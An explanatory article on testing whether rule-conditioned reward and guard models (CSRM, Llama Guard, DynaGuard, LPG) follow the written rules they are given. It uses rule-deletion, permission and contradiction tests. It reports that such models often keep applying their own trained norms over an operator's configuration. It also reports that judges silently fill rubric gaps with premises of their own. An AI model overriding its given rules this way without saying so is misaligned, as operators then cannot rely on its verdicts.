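# Testing whether reward models follow the rules they are given

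## Reward models that receive their rules as text

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of them learn a standard from examples of better and worse responses, so the standard is stored in their parameters and isn't stated when they score a new response. Since 2022, researchers have also built reward models that receive the standard as written rules and should score a response by those rules alone. Ordinary test results are weak evidence of whether they do, because the written rules mostly forbid what the model would have scored low anyway.

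### How a reward model learns a standard

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses to the same prompt and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

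The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs one number, R(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If y₁ is the response that the annotator chose and y₂ the one that the annotator rejected, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

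Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. A gap of 2 between two scores corresponds to an 88% chance that the annotator prefers the response with the higher score. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

The formula does not include the annotator's reasons. Most preference datasets record which response won but not why, so the reward model has to infer the criterion and can get it wrong, for example by preferring long responses to accurate ones. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this point in *RewardAnything* and add that the right criterion varies with the application. A customer-service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail, so the same two responses to the same prompt should rank in opposite orders, but R(x, y) allows only one order.

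This is why a fixed reward model needs retraining when the rules change. Suppose a company decides that its assistant may now discuss a subject it used to refuse to discuss. Every comparison collected under the old rule still favours the refusal, and the reward model has no input where the company could enter the new rule. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to collect new human annotations, retrain the reward model and run RLHF again. That is slow and expensive for an organisation whose rules change often.

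### From Sparrow to rule-based rewards

In an early alternative from DeepMind, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for a dialogue agent named Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They asked people to provoke the agent into breaking one specified rule at a time, and used the resulting ratings to train a single reward model for all the rules. The model's input was the dialogue followed by a yes-or-no question about whether Sparrow had followed a rule, with the text of that rule inserted. They used the probability of the answer to estimate how likely it was that Sparrow had broken the rule.

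Glaese and colleagues compared this rule-conditioned design with a general safety classifier, training both on the same 70% of a set of 538 dialogues. They tested how well each model detected whether a dialogue broke any rule, measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen violating dialogue gets a higher violation score than a randomly chosen compliant one. The rule-conditioned model reached 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77; with half the training data, they reached 0.81 and 0.69. Using separate rules evidently made better use of scarce human labels. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the text of a rule controlled the score, because the researchers took the highest violation probability across all the rules, so a model could confuse one rule with another without lowering its AUC.

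A year later, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta, 2023) applied the same idea to guard models, which are classifiers that label a prompt or a response safe or unsafe, usually under a list of harm categories. The moderation tools of the time each enforced one fixed policy. *Llama Guard* instead put the list of categories into the prompt, with a description of what falls under each. Inan and colleagues annotated 13,997 prompts and responses under six categories of their own and fine-tuned a small language model on three quarters of them. The first word of the model's output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word gives a score. The model was meant to "only take into account the given categories". An operator could then swap the list without any training. Newer guard models keep this arrangement. *SingGuard* (2026), for example, comes with a default list of more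 than 80 fine-grained risk types, which operators can replace.

OpenAI brought written rules back into the reward itself. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had run into the trouble with implicit standards at first hand. Some of their annotators, ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to a user elsewhere, and repairing such a mistake often means labelling the data again. They therefore broke their policy into short propositions about a response, for instance that it contains an apology or that it criticises the user. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates joins the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness alone:

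R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

When the policy changes, staff edit the propositions and the rules that combine them. Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, whereas Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts. The method depends heavily on the grader, whose average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% for the smallest model they tried to 94% for the largest. OpenAI has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. A grader has little room to use its own views on harm when checking whether a response contains an apology, but a great deal when it is given a whole safety policy as prose.

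### The Configurable Safety Reward Model

Jiang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Meta presented the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. CSRM receives the policy as prose. Its input consists of the conversation so far, the last response, and a configuration.

A configuration is the set of written rules supplied to the model with each case. A configuration that comes from an organisation is also called a policy, but reinforcement-learning papers also use "policy" to mean the language model being trained. Each rule in a CSRM configuration consists of a category, such as violence, and a guideline that describes what is acceptable within it. One configuration, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in the Arab world, prohibits any mention of alcoholic drinks or pork.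 A cheerful story about friends drinking beer in a bar is acceptable under the game developer's rules but violates the publisher's.

CSRM outputs a label, "safe" or "unsafe", and a reward. Both come from the probabilities that the underlying language model assigns to its next word. With x for the conversation, y for the response and p for the configuration, the reward is the log-odds of "safe" against "unsafe":

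R(x, y, p) = log [ P("safe" | x, y, p) / P("unsafe" | x, y, p) ].

Each probability is the sum of the probabilities of a few spellings of the word, such as "safe" and "Safe". If "safe" has probability 0.8 and "unsafe" 0.2, the odds are 4 and the reward is about 1.39. Equal probabilities give a reward of 0, and the reward is negative when "unsafe" is more likely. The function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula turns the log-odds back into a value between 0 and 1, here 0.8. Jiang and colleagues define the reward as this value but report average rewards as log-odds, and the same change can look much larger on one scale than on the other. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 looks negligible as a probability but adds 0.7 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

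This formula differs from that of a fixed reward model in its extra argument, p. In principle, a new configuration can change the reward without any change to the model's parameters. But the formula guarantees only that the configuration is in the input, and a trained model could still produce nearly the same reward whatever p contains.

### Reward models, guard models and judges

Three kinds of system now receive rules as text. Reward models output a score used to train another model. Guard models output a label, typically used to block or pass a message in a running product. Judges are general language models prompted to grade a response against given criteria. A set of rules written as grading criteria is called a rubric.

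These categories overlap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classes judges as the most common form of "generative" reward model, which writes its score as text. A guard model's word probabilities can be converted to log-odds, as CSRM's are, and Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard as an alternative reward in their own training runs. They argue that it makes a poor reward because guard models' probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which does not show the model being trained which of two similar responses is slightly better. They say judges that reason at length have the same problem because their probabilities are too flat.

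There is independent evidence that more accurate verdicts do not always make more useful rewards. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges grade responses to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, either with true or false for each criterion or with a rating from 0 to 10. They took the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict. With the more capable of their two judges, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet the models trained on those ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, which leaves more differences between responses to train on.

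A finding about one kind of system therefore applies only partly to the others. All of them are language models with rules in the prompt and habits from training, and all could fail by following those habits instead of the rules. If judges ignore an unusual rubric, that is a good reason to test a reward model for the same fault, but it does not show that a particular reward model has it. CSRM, unlike a general judge, was trained specifically to avoid this fault. Labels also leave out some of the information that matters for a reward. If an edit to a rule moves a response's log-odds from −4 to −1, a guard model's label stays "unsafe" and a test that counts labels records no effect, although the training signal has changed considerably.

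### Why a high score is weak evidence

A model may apply common norms, the ordinary standards of acceptable content it learned in training, regardless of the rules in its configuration. These norms overlap heavily with real configurations. For example, almost any organisation's rules forbid instructions for terrorism, which almost any language model already treats as unacceptable.

In a hypothetical set of 100 test cases, the configuration and common norms lead to the same verdict in 90 cases and to opposite verdicts in the other 10. A model that applies common norms perfectly and never uses the configuration gets 90 right. The table compares it with two other imaginary models.

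| Model | Correct where both agree (90 cases) | Correct where they conflict (10 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies common norms and ignores the configuration | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Applies the configuration, with an error in one case in ten | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Applies the configuration in half of the conflicts, common norms everywhere else | 90 | 5 | 95 |

The total score cannot distinguish a model that ignores its rules from one that follows them with occasional mistakes, and it is higher for a model that disregards the rules in half of the conflicts than for either of these. Only the ten conflicting cases are informative. At the least, a researcher should report the rule-blind baseline, which is the score the model gets when it is not shown the rules, because 90% means little if the baseline is also 90%. Ten cases are also too few, because a model that follows the rules in half of all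 conflicts could easily get anywhere from two to eight of them right. A better design creates conflicts on purpose by editing the rules so that the correct verdict changes.

The results for Llama Guard show this difficulty in a real system. Inan and colleagues tested it on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories, and measured how well the scores separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, with 1 as the perfect result. The score was 0.837 with Llama Guard's original six categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories instead. Inan and colleagues took the improvement as a sign of successful adaptation. But a change of only 0.01 is also what one would expect if the output barely depended on the list, or if the two lists agreed about nearly every prompt. An overall score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

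Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a "residual training-time bias toward common safety norms" in CSRM, which they found by editing the rules. Residual bias is the part of a model's verdicts that still follows common norms when the configuration no longer supports them.

### Three meanings of "held out"

Researchers often defend a result by saying that the test material was held out. For models that receive rules as text, "held out" can mean three different things.

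"Held-out" most often refers to conversations. Inan and colleagues, for example, set aside a quarter of their annotated data for evaluation. Testing on new conversations helps detect a model that has memorised its training cases, but a model that applies common norms to everything can still do well, because those norms cover new conversations too.

A researcher can also hold out policies. Yu and colleagues reserved 50 written principles for their benchmark to test whether a reward model could apply criteria it had not seen in training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports a similar experiment with image guard models, trained under one of five policy levels and tested under all five. Training on an extreme level, such as the one that counts every image as safe, greatly reduced performance on the others. Such tests are more demanding, but a policy can be new to the model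 and still agree with common norms in nine cases out of ten, and then the arithmetic of the table applies again.

Lastly, a researcher can run a leave-one-out test, which deletes the rule that a response violates from the prompt, keeps the response and the other rules the same, and scores the response again. The test involves no retraining, unlike leave-one-out cross-validation, a statistical procedure that trains a model repeatedly, each time without one data point, and checks its prediction for the missing point. It is also unrelated to REINFORCE Leave One Out, a reinforcement-learning algorithm covered in Lambert's book. The test remains valid even if the model saw the deleted rule or the conversation in training, because the correct verdict depends on the rules now in the prompt. If none of them covers the response, the correct verdict is "safe", but a model that relies on common norms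 will still label it "unsafe".

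## Deleting one rule

For a leave-one-out test, the researcher starts with responses that each violate exactly one category of the configuration, called the target category. If a response violated two, the correct verdict would still be "unsafe" after one was deleted, so the case couldn't show whether the reward model follows the edited configuration. The unedited configuration, which forbids the target category, is called the strict configuration.

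The model scores each response with the target category and its guideline in the prompt, then without them. The researcher repeats the comparison on cases that the deletion should not affect, such as responses that violate a category still on the list. The change in verdicts on these cases is the non-target shift. Without this check, a model that becomes more lenient when its prompt gets shorter would seem to have followed the edit.

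Let v(y, p) be 1 if the model labels response y unsafe under configuration p, and 0 if it labels it safe. With p∖t for the configuration without the target category t, researchers report one of two quantities:

fall in the unsafe rate = the average of v(y, p) − v(y, p∖t) over all target cases

flip rate = the share of cases with v(y, p) = 1 for which v(y, p∖t) = 0

The fall in the unsafe rate is a net figure. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 target cases unsafe at first. After the deletion, it relabels 20 of those 80 as safe and, for no good reason, 4 of the other 20 as unsafe. The unsafe rate falls by 0.16, from 0.80 to 0.64, while the flip rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

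The content determines what the test can detect. The story about friends drinking beer violates the Arab publisher's rule on alcohol. A model that ignores its rules and applies common norms labels the story safe before and after the deletion. If another model labels it unsafe with the rule and safe without it, the rule has had an effect. But the story can't expose a bias toward common norms, which mostly allow beer. To find that bias, the researcher needs content that common norms condemn anyway, such as advice on defrauding pensioners, because common norms and the shortened configuration give opposite verdicts only on such content.

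### CSRM on BeaverTails

Jiang and colleagues ran the test on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers that people labelled with 14 categories of harm. An answer can carry several labels, so they used only answers with one label. Under the strict configuration, CSRM labelled 0.843 of the target cases unsafe. Deleting the target category lowered that rate by 0.125, with a non-target shift of 0.02.

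CSRM therefore still labelled about 72% of the target cases unsafe after the rule against them was deleted. If no answers changed from safe to unsafe, about 15% of those originally flagged changed to safe. This response was weak, but the small shift in non-target cases suggests that the model responded to the missing rule and not just to a shorter list.

In their discussion of limitations, Jiang and colleagues call CSRM "strongly but not perfectly gated by the supplied configuration". This description covers both the deletion test and a test that replaces the target category with a rule permitting the content. The unsafe rate fell by 0.708 in the replacement test, so "strongly" is fair there. The word is hard to apply to the deletion test, in which most verdicts did not change.

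CSRM's weak response is more surprising because its training included similar deletions. Jiang and colleagues randomly removed categories from training configurations and sometimes added new ones. They then labeled a conversation "unsafe" if it violated at least one category on the resulting list, and "safe" otherwise. Much of this training used BeaverTails conversations, although the test used separate ones, so both the categories and the kind of edit were familiar, which should have made the test easier.

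Jiang and colleagues also report leave-one-out results only for CSRM. On other tasks, they compare it with Llama Guard 3, Google's guard model ShieldGemma, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general language model from which they trained CSRM. A figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be the most useful addition, since it would show whether the training made the model more or less responsive to deletions. They do not give the number of cases or the results for each category. A separate experiment in their appendix used 599 single-label BeaverTails answers, but the number here may be different. The two setups evidently differ, since CSRM labelled about 91% of the answers in that experiment unsafe when the configuration forbade the content, against 84% here.

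Finally, the published figures are counts of labels, so they don't show cases where the reward rose but stayed below zero. Jiang and colleagues report average rewards for configurations that forbid or permit the content, but not for the one with the rule deleted.

### Deleting rules from longer policies

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a closely related test in *LPG*, which mainly presents the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), a guard model that does most of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of written text. Before building it, they removed the violated rules from policies and tested how three existing models responded. The F1 scores they report for the full policies match the models' scores on an edited version of DynaBench, so the test cases almost certainly come from there.

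*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a benchmark for guard models with user-supplied policies. Its test set has 543 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The policies have a median of ten rules and a maximum of 91. Many of the rules written for the project concern business more than harm, such as "Do not give discounts" and a rule that limits returns to orders placed in the last 60 days.

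For each conversation that violated its policy, Li and colleagues removed every violated rule and kept the others. The general language model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with written reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model that Hoover and colleagues trained specifically to enforce policies supplied in the prompt, changed its verdict in only 36%.

In a control condition, Li and colleagues removed the whole policy and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the model flags). F1 fell below 6% for all three models because they labelled nearly everything safe. It had been 26.9% for Qwen3-4B, 55.1% for its reasoning version and 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B. Such a low score is desirable here, though it would normally count as a failure, because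 an empty policy has no rules to break.

The control changes how to read the 36%. Li and colleagues attribute the models' failure to flip partly to "content priors", meaning views about the content that a model holds regardless of the policy. But if DynaGuard-8B's unsafe verdicts came from the conversations alone, it should have kept flagging them when the policy was empty, and it didn't. Its remaining unsafe verdicts seem to depend on the presence of other rules. One of those rules may cover the conversation, or the model may tend to find a violation whenever it has a list to check. An empty policy may also be such an odd input that the models fall back on "safe" for that reason alone. This doesn't look much like the bias toward common norms that Jiang and colleagues describe in CSRM, but DynaBench is poorly suited to finding that bias because ordinary standards of acceptable content have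 little bearing on matters such as discounts.

Li and colleagues also used the same edit in a benchmark. In 30% of the violating DynaBench conversations, they deleted the violated rules and changed the correct label to "safe". The accuracy of DynaGuard-4B, a smaller relative of DynaGuard-8B, fell from 71.8% on the original test set to 59.5% on the edited one, while LPG's fell from 73.9% to 72.2%. The contrast is suggestive, but they also shuffled the rules in half of the edited set's conversations, so the deletions may account for only part of the drop.

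### Which cases count as flips

Li and colleagues calculate their flip rates on "the unsafe subset", which could mean all the conversations that actually violate the policy or only those the model had originally flagged. The difference matters because, on the first reading, a model that labels everything safe gets a perfect flip rate whatever its rules are.

On the edited DynaBench, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.05% and an F1 of 26.88%. If that set has 543 conversations like the original, Qwen3-4B made about 201 errors. F1 equals 2T / (2T + errors), where T is the number of violations correctly flagged, so T is about 37. The same calculation gives about 125 for DynaGuard-4B, so the set contains at least that many violations. Qwen3-4B therefore labelled at least 88 violations safe, or at least 70% of the total, with the full policy in its prompt.

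If those cases counted as flips, Qwen3-4B's flip rate would have been at least 70% before anyone deleted a rule, but the reported rate after deletion is 64%. Li and colleagues more likely counted only violations that the model had initially flagged.

In that case the 64% is based on about 37 conversations, too few for a precise estimate. They are probably also the most obvious violations, since Qwen3-4B missed most of the others. DynaGuard-8B correctly flagged about 100, which must include many that Qwen3-4B missed. Li and colleagues conclude from the comparison that fine-tuning on policies "eroded" the ability to reason about them. But the two flip rates come from different sets of cases, and the models also differ in size (4 billion and 8 billion parameters). Comparing DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-8B without the fine-tuning, on violations that both flagged, would give much better evidence.

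### Whether a missing rule means permission

Counting "still unsafe" as an error means assuming that a configuration permits everything it doesn't forbid. People seldom read rules that way. A shop's staff handbook may not mention assaulting customers, but no employee takes this as permission. An operator who writes ten rules for a cookery chatbot and leaves out terrorism probably didn't think about terrorism. A guard model that still blocks bomb-making instructions is then doing what the operator would want.

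For some models, the developers have settled the question. CSRM's training labels made "safe" the correct verdict whenever no listed category applied, so by its own specification it made a mistake each time it flagged an answer that no remaining rule covered. *SingGuard* adopts the same convention, and its developers checked that every "unsafe" training example matched a rule in the current list. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model with user-defined policies, builds the convention into the definition of the task. If ℓ₁, …, ℓ_M are the identifiers of the rules in policy p, the correct output for content c is the set

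S*(p, c) = { ℓᵢ : c supports a violation of rule i }.

A rule that isn't in p has no identifier, so it can't be in the set of violated rules. When that set is empty, the model outputs a reserved marker. The model therefore can't flag content without listing a rule, although a biased model could still list the closest remaining rule.

A general language model has had no such training, so the prompt has to specify how to treat content that no rule covers. Some prompts do. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reproduces the instructions for LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, which define content as "Unsafe" if it violates the policy and add that "otherwise, it should be 'Safe'". They also provide a category, "NA: None applying", for content that fits no listed category. By contrast, none of the five configurations that Jiang and colleagues print in full contains a general statement that unlisted content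 is acceptable. The game developer's three rules, for example, cover only violence, discrimination and sexual content, so a model given only those rules has no instruction on whether the developer would accept a recipe for methamphetamine.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report results for the same deletion with and without an explicit default. The experiment would need one extra sentence in the prompt, saying that anything not listed is acceptable. If that sentence changed most of the remaining "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", the original result would reflect an ambiguous prompt more than a bias. This outcome is plausible because CSRM's verdicts change substantially when the configuration expressly permits the content. That change shows that the model can label such content safe when the configuration addresses it directly, and that it applies common norms mainly when the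 configuration doesn't mention the content.

### When another rule still applies

Even with a clear default, "unsafe" can be the correct verdict after a rule is deleted, because another rule may forbid the same content. The BeaverTails categories overlap a good deal. They list hate speech and discrimination separately, and they include a broad category that Jiang and colleagues abbreviate to "Unethical". An answer that explains how to embezzle money may be labeled only as financial crime, but embezzlement is also unethical. If the financial crime rule is deleted and the broad one stays, a careful reader of the rules would still call the answer unsafe.

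Rules in real policies also overlap. The film producer's configuration in Jiang and colleagues' appendix has a rule about drug trafficking and another that prohibits depicting "any other criminal actions". If the drug rule were deleted, a scene that glorifies trafficking would still be prohibited, because trafficking is a crime. The language-learning company's configuration requires all content to respect its "code of ethics", which could cover almost anything.

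Incomplete labels cause a similar problem. The leave-one-out test relies on annotators having found every category that a response violates. If they recorded one violation and overlooked another, the test wrongly treats the response as a single-category case. This is plausible on DynaBench, where a typical policy has around ten rules. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample of 25 test conversations, but those labels record only whether a conversation breaks any rule, so reviewers could agree with a label without noticing a missed second violation.

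Both problems inflate the apparent bias, and nobody has measured by how much. Results by category would help for CSRM. "Unethical" is the only label on 136 of the 599 answers in the appendix experiment, which is enough to test it separately. If this broad category keeps other answers unsafe, deleting it should produce far more flips than deleting a category such as privacy. Researchers could also delete the target category and "Unethical" together, or ask annotators to rejudge each response using only the shortened list.

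### Irrelevant rules and empty lists

A more controlled version of the test removes most of these doubts. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) applied it to LPG-4B, the guard model that Li and colleagues had built partly in response to the failures of other guard models. They wrote their own cases about regulations, in which comparing two numbers determines the correct verdict, so no annotator had to decide which rules a case violated. In one case, a bank may use simplified checks on a dormant retail account holding less than $1,000, and the account holds $2,500.

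Sadhu and colleagues gave LPG-4B 200 violating cases, each with the violated rule and four irrelevant rules from other fields. It flagged 182 of them. When they deleted the violated rule and kept the irrelevant ones, 44.5% of the 182 verdicts changed to "safe". Deleting the entire list changed the same percentage. As a control, they kept the violated rule and added more irrelevant ones, and 2.7% of verdicts wrongly changed to "safe".

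About 100 cases thus kept their unsafe verdict with no rules in the prompt. Neither overlapping rules nor a missed label can explain that. LPG's format requires an unsafe verdict to cite the number of the violated rule, and an empty list has no rule to cite. Ambiguity about whether conduct is permitted when no rule mentions it also explains little, since a rule expressly permitting the conduct flipped only 7.1% of the verdicts.

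Common norms are an unlikely explanation too, because few people have an opinion on the checks a bank should run on dormant accounts. Sadhu and colleagues argue that LPG and similar detectors respond to whether something in the case sounds broadly like a violation. LPG's training may have encouraged this. Li and colleagues gave each training conversation a new selection of rules, but the selection for an unsafe conversation always included the rule it violated. The model could learn to recognise the conversation and would seldom make an error by ignoring the rule. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*: guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overfit the policies in their training prompts. A model that has learned a rule in this way can keep enforcing it after the rule's text is deleted.

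| Model | Test cases | What the researchers deleted | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRM | Harmful answers from BeaverTails | The violated category | About 15%, estimated from the net fall |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaBench conversations | All violated rules | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | DynaBench conversations | All violated rules | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | DynaBench conversations | All violated rules | 36% |
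| LPG-4B | Regulatory cases | The violated rule | 44.5% |
| LPG-4B | Regulatory cases | The whole list | 44.5% |

CSRM has the lowest figure, even though its training included deletions. This doesn't show that it follows its rules less closely than the others. BeaverTails answers are harmful by ordinary standards, so a model has to set those standards aside to label them safe. Most of the DynaBench and regulatory cases don't require this. Ranking the models would require running them on the same cases with the same prompt.

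### Deleting the rules from a whole benchmark

Some researchers use a cruder test in which they delete the rules from every case in a benchmark and check whether accuracy drops. The correct labels stay the same, so this measures how accurate the model is without seeing the rules, not whether its verdicts change when they should.

Sadhu and colleagues did this with an activation probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal state. Across 20 regulatory fields, its AUC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the input and 0.955 with no rule. Removing the description of the case and leaving only the rule cut it to 0.563. The probe clearly didn't need the rules, but they could add little because the descriptions alone were nearly enough to predict the answers. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.931 on the same cases without any rules. Sadhu and colleagues also retrained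 the probe for each condition, so the result doesn't show how an already trained probe would respond if a rule were removed.

In Sadhu and colleagues' results on DynaBench, LPG-4B had an AUC of 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy written for an unrelated case, and 0.913 with no policy. The first two figures suggest that the content of the policy made almost no difference. Sadhu and colleagues' explanation for the third is that LPG accepts only 1,024 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word), so a long policy pushes some of the conversation out. Deleting one rule from a list of ten changes the length of the prompt much less than removing the whole policy, which is a practical reason to prefer the leave-one-out test.

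## Permitting, reversing or contradicting a rule

After a rule is deleted, the configuration no longer addresses the content, so an "unsafe" verdict can always be defended on the ground that the lack of a prohibition isn't permission. The allow test removes most of that defence. The researcher keeps the response and the other rules but replaces the target category with a rule that expressly permits the content. For example, a rule permitting advice on embezzlement replaces one prohibiting it. Common norms still condemn such advice, but a model that continues to label it unsafe is now contradicting a written rule.

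The edit also keeps the number of rules the same, so a model can't pass the test merely by becoming lenient when its prompt gets shorter. But another rule in the list may still prohibit the same content, as in the deletion test. A permissive sentence could also make the model more lenient about everything, so researchers still need to measure the non-target shift.

The permission has to be unconditional. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, the policy that counts every image as safe states that "all speech is permitted", except speech that crosses the boundaries of other policies, such as incitement to violence. A model that flags a violent image under this policy may be applying the exception too broadly rather than ignoring the permission.

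The allow test adds one permission to a CSRM configuration that otherwise consists mainly of prohibitions, and content that no rule covers is still safe by default. An allow-list in computing has the opposite default. A firewall with an allow-list, for example, blocks every connection that the list doesn't name. If a CSRM configuration were an allow-list, "unsafe" would be the correct verdict after a deletion, and only the allow test would reveal a bias toward common norms.

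### CSRM's response to permission

Jiang and colleagues ran the allow test on the same kind of BeaverTails answers as in their deletion test. The unsafe rate on target cases fell by 0.708, from 0.843 to 0.135, and the non-target shift was 0.04. If no answers changed from safe to unsafe, about 84% of those originally flagged changed to safe, compared with about 15% after deletion. The non-target shift was twice as large as in the deletion test, but much smaller relative to the change on target cases.

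Under CSRM's labelling convention, removing a prohibition is equivalent to writing a permission, so a model that had fully learned the convention would have the same unsafe rate after either edit. CSRM's unsafe rate was 0.718 after the prohibition was removed and 0.135 after a permission was written. An operator who wants CSRM to accept something that people ordinarily consider harmful should therefore write a permission and not just remove the prohibition.

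Training probably explains part of the difference. For each training conversation, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write a category under which the conversation would be acceptable, and they sometimes added it to the configuration. They also rewrote guidelines to forbid the worst violations in a category and allow the rest, so CSRM's training data contained plenty of permissive wording.

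Models differ in whether they respond more readily to a permission or a deletion. In Sadhu and colleagues' regulatory cases, replacing the violated rule with an express permission flipped far fewer of LPG-4B's verdicts than deleting the rule did. LPG-4B may have been checking only whether the rule and the case concerned the same subject. A model that does this would react to a permission and a prohibition in the same way, because the two usually mention the same conduct.

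Real permissions also tend to be narrower than the one in the test. The game developer's configuration allows hateful content about nationalities but not about religions or ethnic groups. The film producer's configuration allows scenes of fraud and bribery if the criminals are punished and the script gives no usable advice. A model could follow a blanket permission and still apply these limits incorrectly.

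### A policy that forbids refusal

Deleting a rule and permitting what it prohibited both change the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so a model that outputs "safe" too readily does well on either test. A configuration can also forbid something that common norms approve of, which creates the opposite conflict.

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the policy forbids refusal, so politely declining a harmful request, normally about the safest thing an assistant can do, is a violation. They report that CSRM was the only model in their comparison that adapted to the policy. This single example shows that CSRM can reverse a very common norm, but not how reliably. A set of several hundred refusals, scored under both this policy and an ordinary one, would be easy to build and would show how often CSRM adapts.

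### Scoring both verdicts together

A researcher can guard against models that favour one label by scoring each response under a policy that permits it and a policy that forbids it, and giving credit only if both verdicts are correct. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, did this for guard models that check images. Their benchmark has 2,000 test cases built from 265 images, and 262 of the images are acceptable under some policies and violations under others. They group the cases by image and risk category and calculate, for each group,

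paired score = (pairs with both verdicts correct) / (pairs whose correct verdicts differ),

and then average over the groups.

A model that gives the same verdict under every policy scores 0, because one verdict in each pair must be wrong. Random guessing between "safe" and "unsafe" would score about 25% if only the label counted. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%, although its ordinary accuracy was 51.4%. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, another guard model, had an F1 of 59.2% but a paired score of 3.2%. Large general models did better, with 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 45.5% for GPT-5.4 and 50.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models have appeared since, but these results show that general ability alone had not solved the problem by mid-2026.

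Jiang and colleagues' averages give a range for CSRM on a similar measure. Between 70.8% and 84.3% of the target answers changed from unsafe to safe, because the share of unsafe answers started at 84.3% and had a net fall of 70.8 percentage points. This looks far better than the image models' scores. However, CSRM had a blanket permission and categories familiar from training, whereas many of Song and colleagues' policies depend on details such as whether nudity appears in a medical context.

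### Forbidding and permitting the same content

In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues took 599 BeaverTails answers that each had a single harm label and scored each one three times: with a rule that forbids the content, with a rule that permits it, and with both rules in the same configuration. The table shows the share of answers that CSRM labelled unsafe. It leaves out animal abuse, self-harm and terrorism, which have only 17 cases between them.

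| Category | Cases | Forbidden only | Permitted only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crime | 35 | 0.943 | 0.029 | 0.829 |
| Drugs and weapons | 14 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.643 |
| Hate speech | 29 | 0.793 | 0.103 | 0.586 |
| Violence | 166 | 0.946 | 0.006 | 0.319 |
| Controversial topics | 57 | 0.895 | 0.018 | 0.211 |
| Discrimination | 31 | 0.839 | 0.032 | 0.194 |
| Sexual content | 30 | 0.867 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
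| Misinformation | 16 | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Unethical | 136 | 0.919 | 0.007 | 0.096 |
| Privacy | 68 | 0.956 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

A contradictory configuration has no single correct verdict unless something specifies which rule takes priority, so the contradiction test measures which rule a model favors, not its accuracy. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes the same problem in judges, which often give a firm verdict even though the rubric doesn't specify how to resolve a conflict between its criteria. The paper calls this "silent value completion", because the judge adds a premise of its own without declaring it.

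CSRM's average bias toward the permission was stronger than the "mild bias toward the permissive interpretation" that Jiang and colleagues describe. The rates imply that it labelled about 27% of all 599 answers unsafe when both rules were present, compared with 91% with only the prohibition and less than 2% with only the permission.

But the rate varies widely between categories. With both rules present, CSRM labelled 29 of the 35 financial-crime answers unsafe but only 6 of the 68 privacy answers. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 67% to 92% and 4% to 18%. In five of the 13 categories, including the small animal-abuse and self-harm groups, the rate with both rules is closer to the rate with the prohibition alone than to the rate with the permission alone. Those five categories contain only 92 answers, so they have little effect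 on the overall average. If someone writes a contradictory rule about embezzlement by mistake, CSRM will probably enforce the prohibition.

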